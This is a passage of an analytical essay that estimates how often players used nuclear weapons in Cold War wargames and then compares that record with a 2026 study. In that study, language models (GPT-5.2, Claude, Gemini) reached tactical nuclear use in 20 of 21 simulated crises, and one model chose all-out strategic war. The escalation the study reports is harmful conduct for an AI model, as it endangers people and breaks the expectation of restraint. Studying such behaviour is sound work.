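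Frank Jones quotes one apparent finding from the report, that signals that seem simple and clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, even in a game. This is a believable lesson from the hotline exchanges. But Jones also says the findings are missing, so a researcher should find that sentence in the released text before citing it as an official conclusion.

Karber is the most important witness and had the most roles. He helped create the game, advised Weinberger, and delivered Weinberger's orders while posing as the decision-maker. He gave the interview 39 years later, after Weinberger, Vessey and Schelling had died. Very few people could have known at the time that the orders came from Weinberger himself, so this will be hard to confirm without a document from 1983.

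On the other hand, Karber was in the best position to know, and his story doesn't flatter Weinberger, whom it portrays as ordering first use and then general nuclear war. Karber has an interest in the game seeming important, which could have affected how he described its influence, but it gives him little reason to invent which side fired first.

Langewiesche was a journalist, not a player, and if he learned the sequence of events largely from Karber, his article does not independently confirm Karber's account. Retelling can also introduce errors. Frank Jones writes that the fighting phase ran around the clock for 12 days over seven weeks, but 12 continuous days cannot take seven weeks. The main phase, from 13 to 24 June, contained ten weekdays, so the other two of the 12 days may have been separate sessions.

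Bracken gives a second account from inside the game. In the opening chapter of his book, which Macmillan has put online as *Game Changer*, he argues that official write-ups often leave out the best insights because participants go back to thinking like representatives of their departments. He prefers what players say over coffee, when they have stepped out of their roles. If he is right, even an uncensored report on Proud Prophet might not explain why Blue fired.

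Bracken writes to teach, and his methods suit that purpose. The same chapter narrates a nuclear crisis in the Middle East as a single game, though he openly calls it a "generic synthesis of several games". The result is a vivid picture of how officials react when a rival has nuclear weapons. Counting, however, requires a record of one game's orders in the sequence in which the teams gave them.

Coding first use depends on very little of the disputed detail. The accounts agree that Blue used nuclear weapons before Red did, on the battlefield, after Red had used biological and chemical weapons. They could be wrong about this only if people with no obvious reason to err had all made the same large mistake. The later steps and who gave the orders are less certain.

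In the game, Red answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. Red's players were Americans working from American estimates of Soviet plans, so their response shows that one group of American experts expected Moscow to behave differently than NATO's planners assumed. The common inference, which Frank Jones also makes, that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine goes beyond this evidence.

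### Whether the game changed American policy

Bracken claims that the game had a large influence. He writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts either irresponsible or badly out of line with what American forces could do, and immediately discarded them. By his account, they gave up early nuclear use and launch on warning (firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land). They also realised that Soviet leaders might not accept a ceasefire after a limited strike.

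Weinberger's Defense Guidance for fiscal years 1984 to 1988, parts of which leaked to the press, stated that American nuclear forces "must prevail even under the condition of a prolonged war" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Win, Lose or Draw?*, 2010). If he made such a large shift, from that position to rejecting early use, within a few weeks in 1983, Proud Prophet was one of the most consequential games ever played.

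Public policy shows no such break. Until 1991, NATO kept MC 14/3, which included the option to use nuclear weapons first. Five months after Proud Prophet, NATO staffs were still practising nuclear release in Able Archer 83. This doesn't disprove Bracken's claim, because an American defence secretary couldn't rewrite the alliance's doctrine alone and Able Archer had been planned long in advance. But if Weinberger and Vessey discarded anything, it was from their own thinking or from American plans that remain secret.

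Reagan's views had other sources. He had said in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* covers his briefing on the SIOP and IVY LEAGUE 82, a 1982 exercise. One account of that exercise describes the country's population falling considerably as play went on. Because the president had authority over nuclear weapons, a change in American policy after 1983 could owe more to what Reagan had already seen and decided than to Weinberger's experience in the June game.

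Frank Jones borrows a distinction from the political scientist Jack Levy, who defines learning from experience as a change in a person's beliefs, or in how confident that person is in them. Individuals can learn in this way while their organisations stay the same, unless someone in authority pushes for change. Weinberger, the defence secretary, had that authority and played in Proud Prophet. The SIGMA games apparently failed to influence Johnson because their results went no further than McNamara.

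The game therefore quite likely changed Weinberger's mind about something. Bracken has elsewhere given a more modest account of its main lesson, saying Weinberger learned that the United States was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because officials did not understand how one would develop. That is easier to believe than the claim that several strategies were abandoned immediately. To establish that claim, a historian would need a war plan or policy directive from late 1983 or 1984 that changed after the game, preferably with a memorandum giving the game as the reason.

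The question also affects how to count later games. If word of Proud Prophet spread among officials, players in the second half of the 1980s may have been more cautious because they knew how it had ended, which would make their games less independent of it. Proud Prophet was top secret, so this effect was probably small, but a list of people who played in several games would help to check.

### Free play, or doctrine under stress?

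Proud Prophet easily gave its players an occasion to use nuclear weapons. The harder condition is whether Blue could have refused.

Frank Jones calls Proud Prophet a free-play game, and his account mostly supports this. Weinberger could have given up territory, kept fighting with conventional forces, or offered a ceasefire over the hotline. The war would have gone badly for NATO, but the game could have continued. Proud Prophet's organisers, unlike those of Able Archer 83, would have learned something about NATO's plans whether or not Blue fired. The players also wrongly expected Red to stop after the first strikes, a mistake they would have been unlikely to make if everyone had been following a script.

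Yet the organisers wanted to test existing plans, which required somebody to carry them out. Frank Jones himself says the game highlights "unquestioning adherence to doctrine by decision makers". If Blue's instructions were to apply MC 14/3 when direct defence failed, Blue gave the order to fire partly because it was following instructions. It would then have resembled the War Cabinet in DESERT STRIKE, which may have controlled only the timing of nuclear use.

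Doctrine alone can't explain the decision, though. MC 14/3 was already in force in 1972, when the players in EPSILON 72 fought a limited war without nuclear weapons. Blue in Proud Prophet faced a full-scale invasion, chemical attacks and a collapsing front. Real leaders would also have had war plans in front of them during a crisis, so a realistic game should include the pressure to follow them.

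Tilted scenarios were not unusual either, as the veteran in the WGBH interview recalled, though the players in his games usually chose something less drastic. Weinberger faced a harder situation than they did and chose differently, so Proud Prophet is informative about what senior officials might do when conventional defence fails.

Proud Prophet is less informative about the president. Weinberger and Vessey made the final decisions in the game, but neither could have ordered a nuclear strike in reality. Pauly found that players in earlier games conformed to what they thought the president expected. If nobody above the defence secretary had to approve the shells, Proud Prophet lacked a restraint that would have existed in a real war and that influenced players in other games.

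On balance, Proud Prophet should count as one free-play game with a tactical first use by Blue. The analyst should mark it as a test of existing doctrine and calculate the rate with and without it. It should count only once, despite its hundreds of participants and long chain of strikes, because the strikes all followed from one decision to fire.

Proud Prophet would be reclassified as a scripted exercise if written instructions were found that required Blue to use nuclear weapons once NATO's line broke. Minutes in which Weinberger or his advisers argued about whether to hold back would confirm that it was free play, and would probably be more valuable than the game's outcome.

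### The other games of the 1980s

Researchers looking for nuclear wargames from the 1980s will find Proud Prophet first because it ended in catastrophe, and newspapers are much less likely to write about a game that ended in a ceasefire. Treating Proud Prophet as typical of the decade would therefore overstate how often such games ended in catastrophe.

An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a very different pattern, in which nuclear wargames are notoriously hard to start and players generally have to be ordered to open fire. It attributes this to military men having little to say about why a big war would begin. This is a general impression rather than a count, but it agrees with what the veteran of the Berlin games remembered. It is also a reason to check who gave the order in every game with nuclear use.

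The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, is the obvious place to look for more cases. It sponsored an annual Global War Game from 1979 to 2001, according to the blog post *Global War Game at Naval War College* (2008). *Global War Game* (Hay and Gile, 1993) covers the first five games, Gile's later second volume covers the next five, and John Hanley's dissertation covers the games of 1979 to 1990.

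The first game was set in 1985. According to a forum post by lordroel (2016) that draws on the college's histories, the United States and the Soviet Union first came into conflict in Southwest Asia, when there was an insurgency in Saudi Arabia and worry about oil supplies. A clash between the superpowers would normally give players an occasion to consider nuclear weapons, so this game probably meets that condition.

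According to a synopsis of Gile's second volume carried by the bookseller Blackwell's, the 1979 game was mainly naval, but the organisers soon widened the series to cover military and political decisions more broadly. They used the first five games to test an emerging maritime strategy in several parts of the world. The second series, from 1984 to 1988, was about a major war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

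That purpose could have biased the results towards restraint. Officers testing a naval strategy for a long conventional war have a reason to keep the war conventional, since an early nuclear exchange would end their experiment. The weapons tests in OREGON TRAIL had the opposite problem, because their organisers needed someone to fire the weapons. An analyst should therefore look in the histories for any rule or ruling by Control that discouraged nuclear use.

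It also matters whether each game in the second series started afresh. If players continued the previous year's war, they also inherited its decisions about nuclear weapons, so five years of restraint would count as fewer than five independent cases.

The library's description of Hay and Gile's volume lists themes, ways of employing forces, and game histories, but gives no nuclear outcomes. An analyst will have to code those from the histories themselves, move by move where possible, and the outcomes of the ten games of 1979 to 1988 should stay blank until then. For now, the rate of nuclear use across those ten games and Proud Prophet could be anywhere from 1 in 11 to 11 in 11.

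RAND researchers played another game in 1987, about a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in 1993. According to Hoover's catalogue summary of the report, *A Political-Military Game of Protracted Conventional War in Europe* (1990), the researchers considered whether strategic nuclear weapons could signal the strength of America's commitment to NATO and restore deterrence despite the risk of escalation. They also considered whether attacks on ballistic missile submarines would escalate the war, and how hard it would be to end the fighting if either side occupied part of West Germany.

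The players were clearly thinking about nuclear weapons, but the title suggests that the organisers may have decided in advance that the war would stay conventional. If so, the game can't be counted, for the same reason that an exercise with a scripted nuclear strike can't be.

| Game | What the players faced | Nuclear outcome | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Warsaw Pact invasion with biological and chemical attacks | Tactical first use by Blue | Admit as one game, marked as a test of doctrine, and calculate with and without it |
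| Global War Games, first series, 1979–83 | Conflicts in several regions, starting with Southwest Asia | To be coded from the histories | Leave blank, and check for pressure to keep the war conventional |
| Global War Games, second series, 1984–88 | Major war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact | To be coded from the histories | Leave blank, and check whether each game started afresh |
| RAND game, 1987 | Long conventional war in Europe, set in 1993 | To be coded from the report | Exclude if the rules kept the war conventional |

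## Turning the record into a base rate

Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games that Pauly studied, a rate of 7.7 per cent. One fewer case would have made it 3.8 per cent and one more 11.5 per cent, so the rate needs a range around it. It can change even more depending on which games are included in the denominator and what counts as a single case.

### An interval for two in 26

A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. For two in 26, that gives a range from about minus 3 per cent to 18 per cent, and a negative rate is impossible. The method fails here because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which is unreliable with so few events.

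The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids the problem. It keeps every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and recalculates the standard error for each candidate. Its two limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of games and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With two uses in 26 games, the top line comes to 0.1508 plus or minus 0.1263 and the bottom line to 1.1478, so the limits are 2.1 and 24.1 per cent.

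Pauly's count therefore fits a true rate of one in 40 or one in five, but not one in two. If each game had been a coin toss, the chance of two or fewer nuclear uses in 26 games would have been about 1 in 190,000.

The calculation assumes that the 26 games are independent draws from the population the analyst wants to describe. It doesn't require every game to have carried the same risk. If some scenarios were more dangerous than others, the interval for their average risk would, if anything, be slightly too wide. The interval is too narrow if the games influenced one another, and it can be centred in the wrong place if a game's outcome affected whether its file survived.

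Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, object on more basic grounds that old games don't allow valid tests of statistical significance, because organisers almost never repeated a game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. They cite Pauly's study as an example of work on such games. Their own game, SIGNAL, has three fictional countries and fixed rules, and thousands of people have played it. They concede that it lacks the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar-style game can offer.

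They are right about causes, because 26 different games can't show whether a longer crisis or a stronger adversary led players to use nuclear weapons. An average requires less of the data, since it only describes how often nuclear use occurred across a mixed set of games. Still, the range of 2 to 24 per cent is best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

### Choosing the denominator

Both nuclear uses were against adversaries that had nuclear weapons. The base rate for crises between nuclear powers is therefore two divided by the number of games with such an adversary, a number that has to come from Pauly's appendix. The table gives the results for three possible splits of the 26 games.

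| Games with a nuclear-armed adversary | First-use rate (95% Wilson interval) | Games with a non-nuclear adversary | Upper bound on their rate | Chance that both uses fall in the nuclear-armed group by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15% (4–42%) | 13 | 23% | 24% |
| 16 | 12.5% (3–36%) | 10 | 30% | 37% |
| 20 | 10% (3–30%) | 6 | 50% | 58% |

The upper bound for the non-nuclear group comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no nuclear use in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. This approximation is slightly too high for small groups. With ten games, it gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

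Finding no uses in 13 games is only weak evidence of restraint, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to 23 per cent, which is higher than the 15 per cent observed in the other half of that split. The last column of the table shows that even if the type of adversary made no difference, both uses would fall in the nuclear-armed group in a quarter to more than half of cases, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

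A second way to change the denominator is to drop games whose scenarios gave players no occasion to consider nuclear weapons. The reasons for restraint that Pauly coded help to set a rough limit on the effect. In at least 14 games, players gave a recognisable reason for restraint, so they had presumably discussed nuclear use. If none of the other 12 games included nuclear use, dropping them gives a rate of 2 in 14, or 14 per cent, with an interval of 4 to 40 per cent.

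That is a stress test and shouldn't replace the main figure, because the players in some of the 12 silent games may have defused a dangerous crisis early. The limit isn't firm either, because a stricter reader might also drop a few games like EPSILON 72, whose players discussed nuclear weapons in a crisis too small to need them.

### Counting decisions instead of games

Teams have many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. With two teams and three to six moves, a game has six to 12 team-moves, so 26 games have 156 to 312. Two first uses are therefore 0.6 to 1.3 per cent of team-moves.

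This is much smaller than 7.7 per cent, but it describes the same restraint, and an analyst could mislead people by switching between the two. Payne reported the share of games in which language models used tactical nuclear weapons, so the comparable human figure is also a share of games. Dividing the games into moves adds no information about how rare nuclear use is, because there are still only two events. The Wilson interval for 312 team-moves runs from 0.2 to 2.3 per cent, which is about as wide, relative to the rate, as the interval for whole games.

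The figure of 0.6 to 1.3 per cent also only approximates the hazard rate, the chance that a team fires first on a given move when nobody has fired yet. Once one side has used a nuclear weapon, no later move in that game can be a first use, so the denominator should exclude those later moves. It should also exclude moves by teams that had no nuclear weapons. If half the games had a non-nuclear Red, removing Red's moves from them would raise the range to 0.9 to 1.7 per cent.

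Leaving out the moves after first use makes little difference to the rate in Pauly's games, because 24 of the 26 had no first use, but it makes a large difference where nuclear use is common. Suppose two teams play ten games of six moves each, and one team uses nuclear weapons on the second move of every game. Dividing the ten first uses by all 120 team-moves gives 8 per cent. Leaving out the four moves after first use in each game reduces the total to 40 team-moves and gives a hazard of 25 per cent.

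The hazard rate is useful for comparing games of different lengths. If the chance of first use is h on every team-move, the chance that it happens at some point in a game with m team-moves is

$$1-(1-h)^m$$

If the chance of first use is 1 per cent on each team-move, it is 6 per cent over a game of six team-moves, 11 per cent over 12, and 33 per cent over 40. Nuclear use would therefore be more common in longer games even if the players were no more willing to fire on any given move.

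The real hazard almost certainly varied during a game, since a decision on the first morning of a crisis was less dangerous than one made after a defeat. An exact calculation would require the move on which each of the two first uses came and the number of moves in all 26 games.

### Files that nobody has read

An unread file may record a nuclear use or another case of restraint. If there are m unread games and nuclear weapons were used in u of them, the rate across all games, read and unread, is (2 + u)/(26 + m).

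Suppose there are 40 such games, somewhat more than the 22 to 34 implied by the Pentagon's reported pace and MIT's twelve games. The rate falls to 2 in 66, or 3 per cent, if none of them included nuclear use, and rises to 12 in 66, or 18 per cent, if a quarter did. For the overall rate to reach 50 per cent, 31 of the missing 40 would need to have included nuclear use. That is conceivable, but the missing games would have to be very different from the 26 that Pauly read.

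Catalogues are a poor guide to m. The Hoover Institution's *Historical Games & Materials* collection lists 73 items, of which the Joint War Games Agency issued 14. An item may be a report, an outline or a memorandum, and at least three items concern SIGMA I-64. An analyst who used 73 as the number of games would count some games more than once.

Missing files distort the rate more if a game's outcome affected whether its file was opened. Suppose the file of a game with nuclear use was half as likely to reach Pauly as the file of a game without. Each of his two cases then stands for two games, and the corrected rate is 4 in 28, or 14 per cent. If the files of nuclear games were instead twice as likely to reach him, perhaps because people remembered those games and asked for the records, each case counts as half and the rate is 1 in 25, or 4 per cent. The closed TAU I-67 file is a reason to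 worry about the first bias, but one file isn't enough to estimate its size.

### Why Proud Prophet can't simply be added

Including Proud Prophet, which was played after the period Pauly studied, would make the count 3 in 27, or 11 per cent, but the way the game would enter the sample is a problem.

Proud Prophet comes to mind only because its catastrophic ending made it famous. Including games because they are famous can add cases of nuclear use but hardly ever cases of restraint, so including enough of them would make the base rate arbitrarily high.

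An estimate that includes Proud Prophet should also include every other eligible game from its period, whatever the outcome. If all ten Global War Games from 1979 to 1988 qualified, the combined rate would range from 3 in 37 (8 per cent) if none involved nuclear use to 13 in 37 (35 per cent) if all did. Until someone codes those games, the rate of 3 in 27 is useful only for checking how much one famous case can change the result.

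Similar caution applies to the later series about a war between the United States and China, in which three of 15 games ended in general nuclear war. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, the games left out ethics and broader political considerations, so their design removed some of the restraints that Pauly's players mentioned. The 20 per cent rate also counts only games that ended in general nuclear war, so the rate of first use could be well above it.

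### How the games were connected

The same people played, designed and refereed many of the professional games, so 26 games contain less information than 26 unrelated ones would.

The easiest connection between games to check is whether they shared players. Someone who had seen one crisis end quietly might have taken that lesson into the next, and a persuasive veteran could have influenced several teams. But only 26 of the 148 participants in MIT's first nine senior games played more than once, so the overlap was probably a small problem there. An analyst would need to compare the Pentagon's player lists before assuming the same about its games.

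Shared designers are harder to deal with. If the small group of organisers at MIT and the Pentagon usually wrote scenarios that gave Blue a way out without using nuclear weapons, the low rate partly reflects that habit. RAND's two games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* show how far results can diverge when different people design the game.

Control could steer play, so games run by the same umpires could also have tended toward similar results. Umpires who disliked nuclear endings could have offered a diplomatic opening at the right moment in every game they ran, and umpires who wanted drama could have blocked one.

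Survey statisticians handle this kind of problem by shrinking the sample. If cases come in clusters of average size c, and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

If the games come in clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the 26 games provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. The observed rate is still 7.7 per cent, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 32 per cent. The cluster size and the correlation are both guesses. Two nuclear uses are far too few to estimate the correlation, so the wider interval only illustrates how much uncertainty clustering could add.

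No correction of this kind would remove a bias that all the games shared. A contributor to War on the Rocks warns that games give players a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality. If that was true of the Cold War games, their players used nuclear weapons more readily than real officials would have, and adding more games of the same type would make the base rate more precise but leave it too high.

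### A later game with 580 players

A modern experiment helps test whether Pauly's low rate was peculiar to Cold War officials. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 115 teams play the same game, in places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Just over half the 580 players called themselves senior professionals, and 18 per cent were students or at entry level.

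Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbour called Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first. Teams chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan. Since Other State had not used its nuclear weapons, any nuclear attack by a team would have been first use.

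None of the 115 teams launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, which puts the true rate below about 2.6 per cent by the rule of three. In the second scenario, nine of the 97 teams that played it used nuclear weapons, or 9.3 per cent (Wilson interval 5 to 17 per cent). Dividing the nine by all 115 teams would give 7.8 per cent, but 18 of those teams never played the second scenario, so the near-exact match with Pauly's figure is a coincidence.

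The researchers were studying cyber weapons, and the rate of nuclear use depended heavily on whether a team had one. They randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way to hack into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. They told some teams that they had a "vulnerability", meaning Other State could do the same to them. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability and none of the teams without an exploit.

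The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. No Cold War player had anything like it, so the teams without one are the better comparison. A little under 50 of those teams played the second scenario and none used nuclear weapons, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The units differ as well. Schneider and colleagues counted single teams, each making one plan with no live opponent or umpires to respond, whereas Pauly's games had two sides and several moves. If two teams had faced each other, each with an independent 9.3 per cent chance of firing, at least one would have fired in about 18 per cent of games. That is more than double Pauly's rate but still inside his interval. Real opponents would have reacted to each other, and this experiment doesn't show whether that would have made them more or less likely to fire.

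Some of the nine cases might also not count as first use under the coding rules for the Cold War files. One team with the exploit planned to carry out a cyber attack, give Other State three hours to withdraw, and launch a nuclear attack if it refused. The nuclear order was conditional, and the game had no Control to decide how Other State responded, so the condition could never be met. If the nine include plans like this, 9.3 per cent is too high for a strict count of first use.

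Expertise made no obvious difference. Teams with at least one nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in six of 48 cases, and teams without one in three of 49. These numbers are too small to conclude that experts were more willing to use nuclear weapons, but they don't support the idea that specialist knowledge held Pauly's players back. Results varied by location in the second scenario, where three of Stanford's 15 teams used nuclear weapons but none of the 15 teams at the Naval War College or the 14 at MIT did.

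Teams sometimes restrained their leaders. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". The rate at which teams used nuclear weapons can therefore understate how many individuals were willing to use them, in this game and presumably in the Cold War games, where committees also made the decisions.

### Which rate to use

The best starting figure for most purposes is 2 in 26, quoted with its interval and the period it covers. The other rates below suit narrower questions.

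| Question | Calculation | Rate | Range and main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often did a game in Pauly's set include first use? | 2/26 | 7.7% | 2–24%; about 1.5–32% if the games were as closely related as in the example |
| How often when the adversary had nuclear weapons? | 2 divided by the number of such games | 10–15% if there were 13 to 20 | 3–42% across those splits; take the true number from Pauly's appendix |
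| How often when the adversary had none? | 0 divided by the number of such games | 0% | Up to 3/n, or 23% for 13 games |
| How high might the rate be if weak scenarios were removed? | 2/14 | 14% | 4–40%; probably removes some real restraint |
| How often did a team fire first on a given move? | 2/312 to 2/156 | 0.6–1.3% | Approximate until someone removes the moves that were not at risk |
| What if 40 more games are unread? | 2/66 to 12/66 | 3–18% | Assumes that between none and a quarter of them went nuclear |
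| How often did a modern team fire first when facing invasion and a nuclear threat? | 9/97 | 9.3% | 5–17%; none of the teams without a cyber exploit fired |

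## Judging language-model escalation against the human record

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a study in February 2026 in which the nuclear-use rate for language models was about 12 times the rate in Pauly's games. He tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dated May 2025, and a preview release of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

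Payne based his two fictional countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action and issued a public signal. Each then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. A program shifted territory towards the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright.

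### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne gave every action a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. He counted a game as involving tactical nuclear use if either side reached 450, the score for a limited strike on a military target. That happened in 20 of the 21 games. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

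Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. Claude reached the 450 threshold in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent, for a total of 32 out of 42. Both sides therefore reached it in 12 games, one side in eight, and neither in one.

Some coverage attached the 95 per cent figure to nuclear signalling instead of use. Payne's paper reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. It also reports that both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games and at least one side signalled in all of them. King's College London's press release, *artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives the figure for tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly reports that at least one model used them in 20 of 21 matches.

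A score of 450 or more does not always mean that a side used a nuclear weapon. The actions scored at 850 and 950 are threats against cities and preparations to strike them. Claude's reasoning for one 850 described the threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions when a side apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three different games and nobody used one later in any of them, first use would fall to 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

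Accidents complicate the count further. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace that action with one that was one to three steps more severe. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. A model that only threatened a strike could therefore have "used" a nuclear weapon by accident. Under the coding rules for the Cold War files, an explosion that no team ordered is attributed to Control and does not count as first use. Payne has put his results online, so a researcher could correct the count by comparing the actions the models chose with those the program carried out.

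The accident rule matters most for all-out strategic war, which occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but it had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make a model's action more severe, yet Payne's charts include them as the model's behaviour. The objection is correct, so the paper offers only one example of a model choosing all-out nuclear war.

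Three is still too low a count if strategic use is defined as it was for the Cold War games, where it includes any strike on the adversary's homeland. On Payne's ladder, an attack on a homeland military base is at 575, well below what he calls strategic war. A game between GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at 575, so at least one more game included a strategic strike, whether by choice or by accident.

### Comparing games and moves

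Chance cannot plausibly explain why nuclear weapons were used in 20 of 21 model games but only two of 26 human games. If people and models had the same underlying rate, the probability that 20 or more of the 22 games with nuclear use, out of 47 in total, would be model games is about one in two billion. With the lower count of 17 model games, the probability is about one in 3.5 million.

Those figures treat the 21 games as independent, although they share three models and one program. If the games contained only as much information as three games, one for each model, and all three went nuclear, the probability would still be only about one in 365, so the question is how much of the gap comes from the design of the games.

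Game length explains part of the difference. A professional game had six to 12 team-moves, while Payne's averaged about 31. At the human rate of 0.6 to 1.3 per cent per team-move, a game with 31 team-moves would have an 18 to 33 per cent chance of first use. That is much higher than the rate in Pauly's games, but far below the 95 per cent in Payne's.

The language models made 20 first uses in 658 team-moves, a rate of 3 per cent, which is two to five times the human rate. The 3 per cent is a minimum, because the 658 include moves made after someone had already fired. At that rate, 17 to 31 per cent of games as long as the human ones would include first use, a range that overlaps with the interval for Pauly's games.

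The true figure is probably higher, but calculating it requires the turn of first use in each game, which the paper does not tabulate. The paper does list "turns to nuclear" for the three games that models played against themselves, but that column must count signalling, because it gives turn 6 for the GPT-5.2 game, in which neither side used nuclear weapons. If first use came halfway through the other 20 games on average, the rate before first use would be 5.4 per cent per team-move, and a game as long as the human ones would reach nuclear use 28 to 49 per cent of the time.

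Comparing Cold War teams with Payne's models per move is fairer than comparing them per game, but it is still rough. The teams spent half a day on a move that could contain several orders, messages and contingency plans, whereas the models selected one action per turn.

The LessWrong critique instead uses a third measure, the share of a model's actions that were at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. On Payne's own chart, that share was no more than 11 per cent for any model. Six of the 30 available actions are at that level, a score of 450, or higher, so a player choosing at random would have picked one 20 per cent of the time. This measure makes the models look less prone to nuclear use, but it doesn't contradict the 95 per cent figure. A player with an 11 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 31 choices would do so at least once in 97 per cent of games.

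### What the scenarios told the models

Payne used seven scenarios, four with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the most extreme scenario, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, that failing to act first meant "certain destruction", and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, the enemy was plotting to overthrow the government. That briefing acknowledged the nuclear taboo but said that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

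The other two deadline scenarios had lower stakes but still penalized waiting. In one, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won an entire mineral concession. The other was a standoff in which State Alpha learned that it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence.

The models could still refuse to fire and play on, so the games were not scripted. At the start of one game in the first-strike scenario, Claude sent its forces back to their starting positions, reasoning that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Claude went on to win that game. But a briefing that presents nuclear attack as the only way to survive goes further than anything known from the Cold War files. The closest is DETEX, whose players refused to use small nuclear weapons even though the organisers had made them as attractive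 as possible.

The scenario can greatly affect how far a model escalates, as GPT-5.2's results show. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance about once in 330 times. The deadline games also had different stories, however, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

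However, deadlines cannot explain the whole result, because eight of the nine open-ended games also involved nuclear use. The ninth was the only game of any kind without it. Claude and Gemini accounted for most of the nuclear use in the open-ended games.

The open-ended briefings also discouraged retreat. In the alliance scenario, leaders learned that backing down would set off a cascade of defections, and in the power-transition scenarios, leaders of a declining country learned that retreat would invite challenges around the world. These would be serious concerns for a real government. But Payne's briefings mentioned reputation only as a reason not to retreat, whereas Pauly's players cited it as a reason not to use nuclear weapons.

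Half of the players also played a reckless character, Premier Beta, who was unpredictable, dramatic and highly tolerant of risk. The other half played President Alpha, who was cautious and deliberative. Payne replies that each model behaved in its own distinctive way on whichever side it played, so the historical roles did not determine the results. This is a good answer to the charge that the roles created the differences between models, but it doesn't show how much the roles and briefings raised the rate for all three.

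### How the rules rewarded escalation

Under Payne's rules, choosing the more severe action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A nuclear strike on an opponent fighting with conventional weapons brought an additional advantage. Threats against cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a losing player had a reason, built into the rules, to use one. The models could not see the scores, but they saw how the territorial balance changed after each turn, along with a comparison of the two sides' conventional and nuclear strength.

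The drawbacks of nuclear use were much less prominent. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose all-out war on the same turn. But the game had no neutral countries to alienate, no public to answer to and no allies who might leave in protest. Like the players in the RAND mathematicians' game, a model could use nuclear weapons and continue with its remaining forces.

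The list of actions may also have contributed. Ten of the 30 involved nuclear signalling, threats or strikes, so nuclear options were listed on every turn. Cold War teams wrote their own moves, so a team could consider a strike only after someone proposed it.

A menu alone does not make people choose a nuclear attack. In the first scenario, none of Schneider's 115 human teams chose the one on their list. But each team made only one plan per scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how a menu affects people over 30 choices.

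Payne's menu also put compromise at a disadvantage. Proposing a ceasefire was one of eight de-escalatory actions, all of which scored below zero and so tended to lose territory. The models never chose any of the eight. A Cold War team could hold its position and send a diplomatic proposal in the same move. Payne's models could make conciliatory public statements, but the program moved territory according to the action alone. It is striking that the models never made a concession, but this partly reflects the game's design.

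### No umpires and no colleagues

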